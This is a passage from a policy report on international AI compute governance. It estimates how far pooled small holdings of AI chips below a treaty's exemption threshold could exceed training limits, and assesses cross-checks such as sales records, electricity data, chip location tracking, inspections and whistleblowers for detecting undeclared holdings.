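The third comparison is with the computers that maintain Bitcoin, which Epoch AI values at about $30 billion by multiplying one mining company's costs by the size of the whole network. These machines cannot train AI models, so the comparison shows only how much investment a decentralized network can attract. The same money would pay for a data centre drawing about a gigawatt, enough for a run of 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. That is larger than any run at the 2025 frontier, but if the largest conventional runs grew fivefold a year, they would pass it little more than a year after Grok 4. Decentralized AI had attracted far less investment by mid-2025, when Kryś and colleagues counted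 about $145 million of venture capital in the main start-ups, half a per cent of the value of Bitcoin's equipment.

Epoch AI infers from Folding@home and Bitcoin that the largest networks could become 30 to 3,000 times faster, and could use 50 to 5,000 times as much computation if runs were also longer. It thinks this leaves room for three to six more years of growth at the current rate, which seems too long. At 20-fold a year, a 50-fold increase takes 16 months and a 5,000-fold increase takes less than three years, well short of the five and a half years needed to catch up with the frontier. The error, if it is one, strengthens Epoch's conclusion that decentralized developers could train at frontier scale but are unlikely to assemble the chips this decade. Epoch still expects them not to trail far behind, and concludes that they limit how large a model a government can regulate by watching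 big data centres.

Growth seems to have slowed since the forecast. At 20-fold a year, the largest run should have reached about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP by September 2026, but Covenant-72B, which Lidin and colleagues described in March as the largest of its kind, used less than a tenth of that. Pluralis' *What is Agora?* lists the company's public runs. Their token counts imply about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP in September 2025, 3 × 10²² in May 2026 and 5 × 10²¹ in September 2026. The last run was a test of new software, so the drop does not mean interest had collapsed. With so few projects, one large run could restore the trend.

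### A pool of 1% of the world's AI chips

Epoch made no comparison with clusters just under an exclusion threshold. If owners pooled 1% of the 15.7 million H100-equivalents that existed in December 2025, they would have 157,000, or about 9,800 clusters of 16, the size of the MIRI line. At 990 trillion FLOP/s per H100-equivalent, their combined top speed would be 1.55 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s. At 30% of that speed, they would perform about 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days. After Epoch's sixfold loss, the run would be worth about 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP of centralized training.

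That is about 70 times the level at which the MIRI draft prohibits training, and about a seventh of the computation used for Grok 4. Large companies could train much larger models by linking their own sites over dedicated fibre. With the same 30% and 100 days, Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* estimates that sites drawing ten gigawatts in total could complete a run of 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, some 700 times larger. Such sites would be easy to find and hard to leave out of a declaration.

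The table changes one assumption at a time, except that the loss from scattering also changes with the number of clusters, following Epoch's rule.

| Assumption | Starting value | Low case | High case | Size of run after losses (FLOP) | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of world stock pooled | 1% | 0.1% | 10% | 1 × 10²⁵ to 4 × 10²⁶ | 40-fold |
| Loss for each eightfold increase in clusters | 1.5-fold | 2-fold | 1.1-fold | 2 × 10²⁵ to 3 × 10²⁶ | 14-fold |
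| Length of run | 100 days | 40 days | 1 year | 3 × 10²⁵ to 2 × 10²⁶ | 9-fold |
| World stock (H100-equivalents) | 15.7 million | 12 million | 31 million | 5 × 10²⁵ to 1 × 10²⁶ | 2-fold |
| Share of top speed achieved | 30% | 20% | 40% | 4 × 10²⁵ to 9 × 10²⁵ | 2-fold |
| Precision | 16-bit | 16-bit | 8-bit | 7 × 10²⁵ to 1 × 10²⁶ | 2-fold |

The share pooled is the assumption that matters most and has the least evidence behind it. The high case, 10% of the world stock, is close to the maximum because it would take more than nine-tenths of the 1.7 million H100-equivalents that small owners seem to hold. Even 1% of the world stock would take 9% of those holdings. Actual pools have been much smaller. *ImportAI 449* (2026), a newsletter on AI research, reports about 20 participants in the Covenant-72B training run. Their chips come to about 370 H100-equivalents, or 0.002% of the world stock. The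 example needs over 400 times as much computing power and about 490 times as many sites.

Google's tests with eight clusters of chips suggest that scattering causes only about a 1.1-fold loss. If the loss multiplied by the same factor with each further eightfold increase in clusters, it would reach 1.5-fold at 9,800 clusters. A twofold loss at eight clusters would grow to 21-fold. Nobody has trained a language model on anything like 9,800 sites, so this rule may fail. The starting value for speed is slightly high, since reported figures for Covenant-72B and Pluralis-8B both imply a little over 20% of top speed at 16-bit precision.

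Most of this uncertainty matters little for an agreement with low limits. Every result in the table is at least ten times the MIRI draft's prohibition level of 10²⁴ FLOP. If all the assumptions take their low values together, the run falls to about 9 × 10²³ FLOP, just under that level. Pooled small holdings would be less of a concern for an agreement meant only to prevent runs larger than Grok 4's, since no single change in the table brings the pool up to that size.

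The arithmetic also leaves out memory. Judging by the memory Covenant-72B needed, a cluster at the line could hold a copy of a model with about 107 billion parameters, much smaller than developers would normally choose for a run of 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The owners would have to train a small model on an unusually large amount of text, which gives diminishing returns, or split a larger one among sites, which nobody has done on this scale. The model would probably be weaker than expected for that much compute.

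Robi Rahman's paper for MIRI, *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026), models the question in more detail. It finds that pooled clusters below the proposed line could exceed the proposed training limits, but at a higher cost than a single data centre. However, the model extrapolates far beyond any scale that developers have tested.

### Volunteers, firms and states

Epoch's limit is based on an estimate of how many owners would choose to join a network, which depends on who the owners are and who asks them to join.

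Volunteers have given very little computing power to AI training so far. The Pluralis-8B run had 330 contributor nodes, most of them home cards. But at one point in the run, the project's public dashboard showed contributors supplying only 8% of the computing power, or a little over two of about 29 H100-equivalents. Pluralis itself supplied the other 92%. The proportions may have been different on other days. Still, the run is better evidence that the method works on home cards than that the public will supply enough of them.

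Payment might draw in more people. Projects such as SETI@home, which searched radio signals for extraterrestrial life from 1999 to 2020, relied on goodwill. El Español's *Alquilar tu ordenador para el desarrollo de la IA* (2026) describes companies that offer to pay owners for the use of their idle home computers. Evolving Edge, based in Austin, is at the beta stage, and Far Labs has a waiting list for a platform it has not yet launched. The article shows that firms expect owners to accept payment, but it gives no participant numbers for these companies.

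Small firms and universities own better hardware and have more to lose. A cloud company with spare H100s can rent them to ordinary customers, and rental prices rose in 2026. Under an agreement, joining a prohibited run would also put the business at risk. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) guesses that a criminal ban would cut effort on frontier AI research to between 1% and 10% of its previous level, but calls the figure speculative and dependent on credible enforcement. If pooling fell by as much, and if the firms willing to pool before the ban held 1% of the world's chips, those still willing would hold between 0.01% and 0.1%. Large open networks also have to advertise for participants, and a firm that did so during a ban would attract attention.

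A state could avoid relying on volunteers by ordering universities and public companies to take part or by buying the chips itself. Kryś and colleagues complain that policy discussions often confuse training under one coordinator with community projects. Folding@home and Bitcoin are good evidence about what communities can do, but they provide hardly any about what a government could do if it wanted a model badly enough to direct the work.

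*The Closing Window* (Barnett 2026), a MIRI paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, adds that states expecting a ban might stockpile chips before it starts. They might also refuse to let anyone track the chips in military data centres, and even an honest government would then struggle to convince its rivals that it had no significant stock outside the register. The 157,000 H100-equivalents in the example are a large stock for volunteers but a modest one for a major power. They equal about a quarter of the computing power that Epoch AI estimates SpaceXAI was using in December 2025, and 9% of OpenAI's. The gap between published estimates of China's total stock is about eight times as large as those 157,000 H100-equivalents.

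A state might not choose small sites, because scattering chips wastes computing power and thousands of sites need thousands of people to run them. A state ready to break an agreement might prefer a few hidden facilities of moderate size, which would not count as small holdings. State pooling may still be a concern, because an exclusion threshold makes small sites lawful, so a government could set up many of them openly.

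### Why home cards fare worse

Gaming cards have a large theoretical capacity, but three practical limits make them much less useful in a pool than clusters of data-centre chips.

Memory is the most basic limit, because a gaming card can hold only a slice of a large model. Without compression, the Pluralis system would have had to send hundreds of megabits between one slice and the next for each batch, according to Avraham and colleagues. Sixteen H100s in one room can work on a full copy of a much larger model and exchange data with other sites only occasionally.

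Home connections are also slower and less reliable. The typical upload speed is less than a third of what the Pluralis run required, whereas a firm with 16 H100s can usually buy a faster line.

Availability is the third limit. Over 40 days, a machine joined or left the Pluralis run about every 45 minutes on average, though only a few dozen were connected at a time. Home computers also have other uses, and their owners may want them back in the evening.

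One per cent of the estimated gaming stock is a million cards, with the capacity of about 80,000 H100s, but slow speed and short hours would limit how much training they could do. If each card trained for eight hours a day at 20% of its top speed, the million cards would complete roughly 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days, before subtracting any loss from the cards being scattered. The 9,800 data-centre clusters in the earlier example would complete about nine times as much, with a hundredth as many owners. A million cards is also more than three times as many as Folding@home had at its peak.

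### Uses that need fewer chips

Training a large model from scratch is the most demanding use of pooled chips. Running models, modifying them and doing research on them need far less hardware.

Barnett points out that a model whose training required 10,000 to 100,000 graphics processors can run on a cluster of only a few. The parameters of the largest open models take up about 1 terabyte, so they fit in the 1,280 GB of memory in an exempt cluster. Each cluster could run its own copy without communicating with the others, so all 157,000 H100-equivalents in the example would be useful, without the sixfold loss. *Beyond Training* (2026), a study of how governments might regulate the running of models, warns that many small deployments may together use as much computing power as one frontier deployment while each stays too small to detect. In such cases it falls back on governing the hardware,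 which helps only if the authorities know where the chips are.

Home cards can do some of this work too. *Petals*, software from the open research collaboration BigScience, splits a model among volunteers' computers and can run models as large as the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. It produces up to 6 tokens per second with a 70-billion-parameter model and up to 4 with a 180-billion-parameter one, which is fast enough for chat but too slow for heavy use. The same network can also be used for fine-tuning, which means adjusting an existing model for a particular task.

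Whether this is dangerous depends on which models exist. Barnett argues that if someone trained a catastrophically dangerous model, governments would have to monitor even small clusters that could run it, which might be prohibitively difficult. Deleting the model would not remove the need for monitoring, because no state could prove to the others that it had destroyed every copy. An exclusion threshold that is reasonable for training could therefore become too high once anyone, in any country, trained such a model.

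Post-training lies between running a model and training one from scratch. A single cluster at the MIRI line could reach the draft's post-training ceiling in 73 days. Pooling could shorten that time, but results in practice have been mixed. INTELLECT-2, the largest example, seems to do worse on tests than the model it started from, though Kryś and colleagues cannot tell whether the cause was the scattered hardware or a more general flaw in the method.

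Research experiments may need the least computing power relative to their effect. Scher cites an analysis of the new algorithms in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that developers had created about half of them with fewer than 8 H100-equivalents, or about 10²¹ FLOP in total. An exempt cluster of 16 could do that much computing in less than a day. Larger holdings help with the next stage, testing ideas at scale, because many that work in small experiments fail in large runs, and some of the most important improvements behave differently there. Pooling does not remove the need for large-scale tests, but a few dozen small clusters could test many ideas at once without being connected.

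Better algorithms would make every pool more powerful. Barnett reports estimates of the annual improvement as high as 60-fold, far above the threefold rate that the MIRI draft assumes. At 60-fold, the example's 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP run, done a year later, would match a 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP run with current algorithms, a bigger change than any assumption in the table makes. Scher expects AI systems to take over much of the research within several years. Some may be small enough to run on consumer hardware, and they would be considerably harder to detect than human researchers.

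## Which cross-checks reach small holdings

Pooled small holdings could support a training run that the MIRI draft prohibits, so other states will want to know how many such holdings exist. Because exempt owners declare nothing, most of that information has to come from cross-checks.

In an appendix to the draft, Scher and colleagues rate eleven checks at each cluster size, once for a government searching its own territory and once for other states that want to confirm the result. In the table, "strong" means they rated the check "very useful", "partial" means the check helps but nobody can rely on it, and a dash means they gave no rating. The numbers in the headings are cluster sizes in H100-equivalents.

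| Check | Home government: 1,000 | 100 | 16 | Other states: 1,000 | 100 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owner reporting | Strong | Strong | Strong | Strong | Strong | Strong |
| Sales records | Strong | Partial | Partial | Strong | Strong | Strong |
| Inspections | Strong | Strong | Partial | Strong | Strong | Partial |
| Storage and compensation | Partial | Strong | Strong | Partial | Partial | Partial |
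| Satellites and aircraft | Partial | – | – | Partial | – | – |
| Electricity monitoring | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| Interviews and informants | Strong | Strong | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| Location tracking by firmware | – | Partial | Partial | – | Partial | Partial |
| Sting operations | – | Strong | Strong | – | – | – |
| Black-market monitoring | Partial | Strong | Strong | Strong | Strong | Strong |
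| Whistleblowers | Partial | Partial | Partial | Strong | Strong | Strong |

None of the eleven cross-checks has a rating for a single H100. The ratings are Scher and colleagues' judgement, not the result of trials, and some look generous. They rate owner reporting as strong for other states even at 16 chips, but a foreign government that reads the host's register is only reading the declaration itself, so it gets no independent evidence. At 100 and 16 chips, they rate sales records higher for other states than for the home government, even though they expect the home government to have complete records and foreign inspectors to see only samples. One possible reason is that other states worry mainly about secret government projects, which buy in bulk and leave a clearer trail.

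### Owner reporting, penalties and compensation

Reporting works for holdings of any size if owners know the rule and obey it. Most organisations with $500,000 of servers list their equipment for accounting or insurance, so a firm with 24 H100s could answer a government questionnaire in an afternoon. The questionnaire would miss owners who misread the rule, such as the internet café with 60 gaming computers, and owners who choose not to answer.

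Penalties influence only owners who deliberately choose whether to register. Suppose registering costs a firm $20,000 a year in moved machines and lost time, and inspectors reach 1 in 100 firms each year. A firm that cares only about money would register if the fine were above $2 million. That fine would bankrupt many small firms, and courts might refuse to impose it. Heavy fines could also discourage honest owners from reporting an omission they notice late, unless the law allows a period for corrections.

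Scher and colleagues also propose paying owners to cooperate. A government could buy the chips, or let owners keep them in a monitored facility with subsidised electricity. It could also buy broken chips at a reduced price and certify their destruction. At the 2025 price of roughly $31,000 per H100, buying all of the 1.7 million H100-equivalents that may belong to small owners worldwide would cost about $53 billion. The cost would be lower if many owners kept their chips and accepted monitoring. Payment is most useful for owners just above the threshold, who have the most to lose from registration relative to the value of their machines.

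### Sales and warranty records

Scher and colleagues would collect several years of sales records from chip designers such as NVIDIA, AMD and Huawei, from smaller companies such as Cerebras and Groq, and from server makers. A 16-chip cluster usually appears in these records as an order for two servers with a delivery address. The records therefore cover purchases below the exclusion threshold, down to a single server, but they identify the first buyer, who may no longer own the chips.

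Sales records become less complete with each resale. Mollman (2026), in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, reports that NVIDIA's chief executive told a US Senate committee on 3 December that people were smuggling computers with the company's chips into China. According to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026), Huang said the diversion occurred among "our customers' customers' customer" and blamed a supply chain too complicated to track. If each seller in a chain can produce records for nine chips in ten, 73% of the chips have complete records after three sales, and 59% after five.

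Records can leave doubts even about a very large customer. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reports that C4ADS, a non-profit that investigates illicit trade, linked $4.6 billion of hardware purchases to Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company. In early November 2026, Huang said NVIDIA had counted every one of its chips at Megaspeed. A month later he told the Senate that NVIDIA was investigating whether Megaspeed or its affiliates had smuggled chips, and that it had stopped selling to the company after failing to complete some inspections of shipments. He said NVIDIA had found no proof, and Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. A university with two servers is simpler to check, but a government would have thousands of such owners to check.

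Trade records sometimes reveal much smaller flows. C4ADS also traced $13.4 million of A100, H100 and AD102 processors moving through Southeast Asia between 2022 and 2025, enough to buy about 430 H100s, or 27 clusters of 16. The AD102 is the processor in the RTX 4090, so customs records can reveal gaming hardware when traders ship it in bulk. Customs records do not cover sales within one country.

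Export licences are less useful for finding small owners. US records released in November 2026 show approvals for nearly 880,000 NVIDIA and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Tencent and Alibaba accounted for about a quarter of them. None of the approved chips had shipped by May, so an inspector who treated the licences as a list of holdings would have looked for hundreds of thousands of chips that had never arrived.

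Warranty records could fill part of the gap for gaming cards. A manufacturer usually learns an owner's name when the owner registers a card or sends it back for repair. This can identify a second-hand buyer if the warranty still applies. If 3% of the 100 million RTX cards went back for repair, the records would cover 3 million cards, but nearly all would be irrelevant because their owners have only one. Records of bulk purchases would be far more useful, since it takes at least 38 of the fastest cards to exceed the MIRI limit.

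### Records of cloud firms and landlords

Small cloud companies are easier to find than other small owners because they have to advertise for customers. Their invoices show how many chips they rent out, and an inspector can compare that number with what they declare.

Many other firms rent cabinets in shared data centres, where the landlord also bills them for electricity. A cabinet there typically draws less than 10 kilowatts, whereas two servers with eight H100s each can together draw about 20. The landlord's records could therefore reveal a 16-chip cluster that the electricity company would never notice. Those records would not cover machines that owners keep on their own premises, as many universities and design studios do.

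Companies that rent out home computers would also have lists of gaming cards, but only for owners who have signed up. Operators of decentralized training networks have similar records of their participants. These lists are better evidence that cards are being pooled than of how many cards exist.

Governments have started to ask cloud firms for more information, but at a much larger scale. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) describes a US Commerce Department rule issued on 16 November 2026. It requires a licence to export advanced chips to any data centre that will give companies based in China and certain other countries access to more than 12 million TPP, which is about 750 H100s, or 47 times the MIRI line. Data centres must also check who owns or controls their customers. The rule counts linked data centres together, which helps against pooling,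 but a start-up renting 64 chips is far below its limit.

Malaysia's trade minister announced in November that data centres there would have to disclose their AI chip imports and electricity use. Comparing the two figures could expose errors in either, because a site cannot run 1,000 H100s with only enough power for 100.

### Electricity and satellite data

An H100 draws 700 watts, so 16 of them draw 11.2 kilowatts. A complete eight-chip server, with its processors, fans and other parts, draws at most about 10 kilowatts, and two servers with their cooling need perhaps 25 to 30. The table compares this with ordinary electricity users. The averages for homes and businesses come from US government energy statistics, and the supermarket figure is approximate.

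| Load | Typical draw |
|---|---|
| Average US home | 1.2 kW |
| Average US commercial customer | About 8 kW |
| 16 H100s, chips only | 11 kW |
| 48 RTX 4090s, cards only | 22 kW |
| 16 H100s with servers and cooling | 25 to 30 kW at full load |
| Large supermarket | About 250 kW |
| Site of 10,000 H100-equivalents | About 10,000 kW |

An average American home uses nearly twice as much electricity as one H100, although Scher and colleagues compare the two. A cluster of 16 H100s uses about three times as much as an average business and about a tenth as much as a large supermarket. If one in twenty of the roughly 19 million commercial electricity customers in the United States uses at least as much as the cluster, inspectors would have 950,000 candidates. Even if 5,000 of them were undeclared clusters, only 1 visit in 190 would find one on average.

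AI servers often run day and night, so their pattern of electricity use is more informative than the total. But telephone exchanges, cold stores and ordinary server rooms also have steady loads. Electricity data could support a suspicion that came from sales records, but inspectors who relied on them alone would mostly visit the wrong places. The data are more useful for homes, where a constant load of 20 kilowatts is about 17 times the average and an electricity company might already have asked about it. A single gaming computer uses about as much as a small electric heater, so it probably wouldn't stand out.

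Satellites work even less well. Scher and colleagues give them a partial rating at 1,000 H100-equivalents and none below that, because two servers fit in one cabinet and need no visible equipment. Satellite images still help indirectly, because inspectors can use them to account for the largest sites and then spend their time on records and visits.

### Whistleblowers and undercover work

Whistleblowers can report a holding of any size, but fewer people know about small ones. If each person who knows has a 1% chance of reporting the holding, the chance of at least one report is 5% when five people know, 63% when 100 know, and almost 100% when 1,000 know. These figures assume that people decide independently, but colleagues often share loyalties and fears.

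Whistleblowers are more likely to expose a network of small sites than a single small site. MIRI estimates that a secret frontier-scale run on scattered hardware would need tens of thousands of nodes, with technicians visiting each of them, and thinks no organiser could guarantee everyone's silence. A network of 9,800 clusters of 16, with five people at each, would involve 49,000 people. They are less likely to report it if most of them think the machines have an ordinary purpose. Whistleblowers also wouldn't expose careless owners, whose staff don't know that anyone has broken a rule.

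The MIRI draft would keep confidential the identities of people who report violations, offer them and their families asylum, and arrange safe travel. Scher and colleagues point out that nothing in the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty or its safeguards shields an informant from their own government. They considered paying whistleblowers but left this out because states might see it as bribing citizens to defect.

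US legislators have proposed payments for a narrower purpose, the reporting of export violations. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act would give people who report them 10 to 30% of the resulting fines, *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate* reports. It would also ban retaliation by employers and require an investigation within 60 days of a credible report. The Senate passed the bill and sent it to the House. A percentage of the fine is a strong incentive when a smuggling network has moved $100 million of chips, but a much weaker one when a design studio has one undeclared server.

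Police can also look for small quantities of chips by posing as buyers or sellers. Scher and colleagues give such operations a strong rating at 100 and 16 chips for the home government, and none for other states because of sovereignty problems. Undercover work and black-market monitoring, which includes informal resale and repair shops, can find chips that no longer appear in sales records, but they miss owners who don't plan to trade.

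### Chips that report their location

Chips can in principle report their location from a holding of any size, but in practice this check covers only chips that support it and whose owners have turned it on.

NVIDIA's version is Fleet Intelligence, software that data-centre operators install to monitor their processors. TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling* explains that the software estimates a chip's location by timing messages between the chip and NVIDIA's servers. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a round trip of 10 milliseconds puts the chip within 1,000 kilometres of the server. That may show that a chip has left a region, but it doesn't identify the building or count the chips inside.

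The tool relies on security functions that NVIDIA builds into its recent data-centre chips but not its gaming cards. It was to work first on the Blackwell generation, released from late 2024, while the company studied how to support the older H100 and A100. In *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, Jacobs judged it unlikely to do much against smuggling because operators could decline to take part. The software also cannot disable a chip.

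NVIDIA has since made it compulsory for some customers. In early November 2026, Tom's Hardware reported that cloud companies in Southeast Asia would have to enrol to become official NVIDIA partners. Later that month, NVIDIA extended the requirement to all neoclouds outside the United States. The software then covered more than 100,000 data-centre processors, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. Even if all of these were Blackwell chips, they would provide less than 1% of the world's AI computing power. According to Infobae's *Nvidia exigirá a las nubes de IA fuera de Estados Unidos verificar* (2026), NVIDIA had not said when the requirement would begin, which chip generations it would cover or what would happen to companies that refused. The requirement does not apply to universities, ordinary firms or home users.

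The US Chip Security Act would give location checks a legal basis. Its sponsors introduced it in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42 to 0 in March 2026, as ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026) reports. The Senate included it in its version of the annual defence bill, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). On 1 December, Lau and colleagues reported that legislators were still circulating revised wording and that House leaders of both parties favoured adding chip restrictions to the final bill. The Act was not yet law by the Senate hearing two days later.

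The dispute over whether chip tracking is technically feasible seems smaller than public statements suggest. The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes NVIDIA, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March. But Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the bill, says NVIDIA's staff told him privately that the company could meet them (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). NVIDIA put nothing in writing and did not respond to a request to confirm this.

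The Chip Security Act would not require chips to report their location, despite its reputation as a tracking law. Under the committee's text, the Commerce Department could accept periodic audits of the buyer's site instead, and it could waive some requirements. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that the text does not require audits to be random or at short notice. She says she has no legal expertise, but she quotes the relevant clauses. The main duty would begin up to a year after the bill became law, and any requirement for stronger mechanisms could take about four years.

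The bill's duty applies only to products exported, re-exported or transferred "to or within a foreign country". Chips that stay in the United States, which has more than 70% of the world's AI computing power, fall outside it. So do chips already abroad that stay with their owners, although a later resale could bring them in. Whether gaming cards count depends on how the final text defines a covered product. US export rules already restrict the RTX 4090, so a definition based on them could include the fastest gaming cards but leave out the great majority. One optional clause may matter more for a future declaration because it would let the Commerce Department record the location and user of every exported advanced chip.

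The MIRI draft would require any performance or security update for older chips to include location tracking from the first day of the agreement. Many owners would accept the tracking to get the updates. Chips that aren't updated would stay untracked, and Scher and colleagues doubt that current chips are secure enough to rely on against a state. China is also unlikely to accept a check that runs through an American company's servers unless it can verify how the check works. Its internet regulator has already questioned NVIDIA about whether the company's location features could give the United States a way into Chinese systems, which NVIDIA denies.

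### Challenge inspections and random visits

In a challenge inspection, one state demands to visit a site in another because it suspects a violation. Under the MIRI draft, the host must give access within 24 hours, and officials can watch the site and search departing vehicles in the meantime. The size of the holding makes no difference once inspectors know its location. MIRI adds that a visit to one small site could uncover evidence that leads to the rest of a network.

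The main limit is the number of visits, which the draft caps at 20 per state per year. If inspectors used all 20 on randomly chosen sites, and 1 site in 100 was in breach, they would have an 18% chance of finding at least one breach. Each inspection also needs the consensus of the Executive Council, so the United States and China could each block visits to their own territory. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the model for this procedure, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the convention's council vote to stop it, but no state requested one in the convention's first 25 years.

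The home government can make many more random inspection visits. If a share *f* of sites is in breach, the chance that *n* random visits all find nothing is (1 − *f*)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of finding at least one breach, this has to fall to 5%, which takes about 3/*f* visits. The last column assumes that two inspectors working together complete 600 visits a year.

| Share of sites in breach | Visits needed | Work for one pair of inspectors |
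|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 29 | 2 or 3 weeks |
| 1 in 100 | About 300 | 6 months |
| 1 in 1,000 | About 3,000 | 5 years |
| 1 in 10,000 | About 30,000 | 50 years |

The last row applies to a very long list of sites. If only one of 10,000 sites is in breach, visiting 9,500 of them gives a 95% chance of finding it. If inspectors notice a breach only half the time, they need twice as many visits. They could easily miss a breach that involves linking chips to another site, because the machines may not be connected on the day of the visit.

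Inspections that find no violations give only modest reassurance. After 300 such visits, a government can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1 site in 100 is in breach. If it has 17,000 exempt sites, up to about 170 could still be in breach. If each of those had a cluster of 16 H100s, the clusters linked together could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about 12 days, given the draft's assumptions about speed and Epoch's estimate of the loss from scattering.

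Getting a list of sites to draw from would be harder than funding random visits, since 50 pairs of inspectors could make 30,000 visits in a year. Exempt owners don't have to register, so no list of them exists. A government could build one from sales records, but random visits to the sites on it would show nothing about owners the records missed.

### Estimating how many owners are missing

Comparing two incomplete lists of owners can give an estimate of how many owners are on neither. Biologists estimate animal populations this way, by marking some animals and checking how many marked ones turn up in a later catch.

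Suppose server makers' sales records identify 4,000 holders of small clusters, and data-centre landlords' records identify 1,000. If 800 names are on both lists, the sales records contain 80% of the landlords' names. If the sales records also contain 80% of all holders, there are 4,000 ÷ 0.8 = 5,000 holders. The two lists together name 4,200 different holders, so about 800 are on neither. In 95% of cases, chance alone would move the estimated total by at most about 140 either way.

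The calculation is valid only if appearing on one list makes an owner no more or less likely to appear on the other. Suppose another 2,000 owners avoid both lists. The lists would still have 4,000 and 1,000 names with 800 in common, so the estimate would still be 5,000, although the true total is 7,000. The lists would also be the same with 20,000 such owners and a true total of 25,000, so the error can't be detected from the two lists alone.

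Ordinary buying and hosting habits can cause a milder version of the problem. A well-organised firm tends to buy from an established server maker and rent space in a data centre, which puts it on both lists, while a firm that buys second-hand and keeps its servers in a back room is on neither. The table shows how the estimate changes if owners on one list have higher or lower odds of being on the other than owners who are not.

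| Odds of being on the second list, for owners on the first compared with the rest | Owners on neither list | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Half as high | 400 | 4,600 |
| Equal | 800 | 5,000 |
| 3 times as high | 2,400 | 6,600 |
| 10 times as high | 8,000 | 12,200 |

Small clerical errors also matter. If officials fail to match 80 of the 800 shared names, perhaps because some firms trade under other names, the estimate of unlisted owners rises from 800 to nearly 1,300. A third list can show whether some pairs of lists are related, but it cannot reveal owners who avoid all three.

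A random sample of buildings would make a much better second list, because owners could not influence whether their buildings were on it. If inspectors found 50 clusters in the sampled buildings and 40 were already in the sales records, those records would cover about 80% of all clusters, give or take about 11 percentage points. But the United States has nearly 6 million commercial buildings. If 5,000 of them held a small cluster, inspectors would need about 60,000 visits to find 50.

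### Legal limits on searches

Visits on that scale would depend on the law as well as on staff. In the United States, the Supreme Court ruled in 1967 that housing inspectors need a warrant if an occupant refuses them entry, and applied the same rule to business premises. In 1978 it extended the rule to workplace safety inspections. But it accepted that a warrant for a routine inspection can rest on a neutral plan for choosing sites, without suspicion of a particular owner. A random draw probably qualifies. Judges might be stricter if the inspection's real purpose was to find evidence of a crime, or if the site was a home.

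Inspectors can enter without a warrant in a few closely regulated trades, such as firearms dealing. A government could also make inspection a condition of a licence for cloud companies. Neither route reaches exempt owners, who have no licence and often work in trades unrelated to AI.

US courts also limit remote checks. In 2001, the Supreme Court held that police need a warrant to point a thermal camera at a house, which would restrict aerial searches for waste heat from home computers. In 2018, a federal appeals court ruled that a city's collection of detailed electricity readings from homes was a search, but allowed it partly because the city was not collecting the data for criminal investigations. A court might not allow a programme that used the same readings to look for illegal chips.

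European human rights law protects homes and, to a lesser extent, business premises. Some countries give the authorities much more freedom to inspect, so the same inspection programme could be lawful in one state party and not in another. The states with the strongest legal protections might then be the least able to prove that their declarations are complete.

Refusals also weaken the statistics. If 60 of 300 randomly chosen owners turn inspectors away and the other 240 pass inspection, the inspectors still have no evidence about the 60. Courts could issue warrants for them, but a programme that needs a court order for every fifth visit would be slow.

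### Careless owners and unwilling governments

Most of these checks depend on the home government wanting to find what is missing. An honest state with careless owners can use all of them, except any that its courts rule out. Mistakes by owners are unlikely to be coordinated, so a firm that overlooks the registration rule will often still appear in sales records, rental contracts or insurance files. Two-list estimates would be imperfect but useful, and other states could check the work by joining some of the visits.

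A state that wants to hide some of its holdings controls most of the evidence about them. It runs the register and the police, and it can instruct electricity companies and domestic chip makers. It would leave the sites with hidden holdings off any list it supplied for random visits, and it could keep those sites off any second list too. Scher and colleagues propose that the agreement's technical body pass everything it learns to the United States and China, which would each run their own checks. But they concede that gathering intelligence on rivals' activities inside military facilities may not be feasible.

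The state would not fully control four sources: foreign manufacturers' sales records, foreign intelligence on smuggling, whistleblowers who can leave the country, and challenge inspections. The sales records would be the most systematic, but they cover only imported chips. For chips that Huawei makes and sells within China, other states would depend on Chinese records.

A single undeclared cluster doesn't show whether its owner was careless or a government was hiding it. Under the draft, a state that suspects a violation can ask for an explanation, and the other government has 36 hours to acknowledge the request and five days to clarify. An honest government could use that time to visit the owner and correct the register.

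The pattern of omissions is more informative than any single omission. Suppose government bodies own a tenth of a country's known small clusters, and inspectors find ten undeclared ones. If every cluster were equally likely to be omitted, whoever owned it, the chance that eight or more of the ten belonged to government bodies would be less than one in a million. Other states would have good reason to suspect a policy of concealment, although poor records at a few ministries could produce the same result.

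## What other attempts to register many small holders have found

Nobody has tried to register small holdings of AI chips, so estimates of how well the cross-checks would work rest on judgement and arithmetic. But governments have tried to count or control other things that many people hold in small amounts. Four of these attempts resemble a chip declaration in useful ways: China's ban on Bitcoin mining, the exemptions in nuclear safeguards, the US system for tracking radioactive sources, and New Zealand's purchase of banned firearms. None was a controlled experiment, so their outcomes are clearer than the causes.

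### China's ban on Bitcoin mining

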